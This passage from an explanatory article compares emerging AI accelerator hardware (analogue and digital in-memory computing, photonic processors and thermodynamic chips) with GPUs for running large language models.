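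An analogue version stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny component, which is how easily it conducts electricity. The current through the component equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 5, the total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1. The circuit does this multiplication and addition without fetching the weights. However, noise makes the result imprecise, and converting it back into digital form uses energy and space.

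In 2025, researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany published an analogue design for attention that keeps the key-value cache inside the circuits that calculate with it. They estimated that it would use up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU to compute attention. The rest of the model would still need other hardware. In simulations, a model using the design performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K2.6 has more than 600 times as many.

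Digital in-memory chips are much closer to practical use. The Californian start-up d-Matrix sells a card, Corsair, that multiplies numbers inside its SRAM. The company says a rack of these cards can run Llama 3 70B at 500 tokens a second for each user. That is a useful speed for a fairly large model, but each card has only 2 gigabytes of SRAM, so Corsair has the same capacity problem as Groq's and Cerebras's chips. Patel and Singh consider processing in memory the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem, but as an addition to GPUs.

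### Photonic and thermodynamic chips

A photonic chip calculates with light, representing each input as the brightness of a beam and each weight as the fraction of light a component lets through. If a beam of brightness 4 meets a component that passes half the light, it comes out with brightness 2. A detector can add up several beams at once.

In 2025, the American company Lightmatter described one of the most advanced photonic processors in *Nature*. It ran several standard neural networks, including the early language model BERT, with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second, about 1/34 of the BF16 rate of Nvidia's B200, and fewer operations per watt than the B200.

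Faster arithmetic on photonic processors wouldn't remove the limit on decode, because they still have to fetch their weights from electronic memory. Patel and Singh judge that photonic computing is not yet ready for production use with the largest models. Light is more practical for carrying data between chips, as it already does in Google's optical switches. Cerebras is developing a photonic layer to speed up its wafers' slow external links.

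Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical noise that other chips are designed to suppress. Their basic circuit flips between 0 and 1 by itself, and a control voltage sets how often it is in each state. Connected circuits influence one another, so the group settles into some patterns more often than others. A model can generate an image by sampling these patterns, instead of calculating probabilities and drawing random numbers separately.

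Extropic, an American start-up, estimated in 2025 that such a chip could match a GPU on a simple image test using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The test used 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, and the estimate came from simulations and measurements of small circuits.

A bigger version of this chip would not be enough to run a large language model. Transformers consist mostly of exact matrix multiplications, which thermodynamic circuits don't naturally perform, so researchers would probably have to develop a different kind of model first. Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" describes this situation. So far, mainly start-ups are taking the risk.
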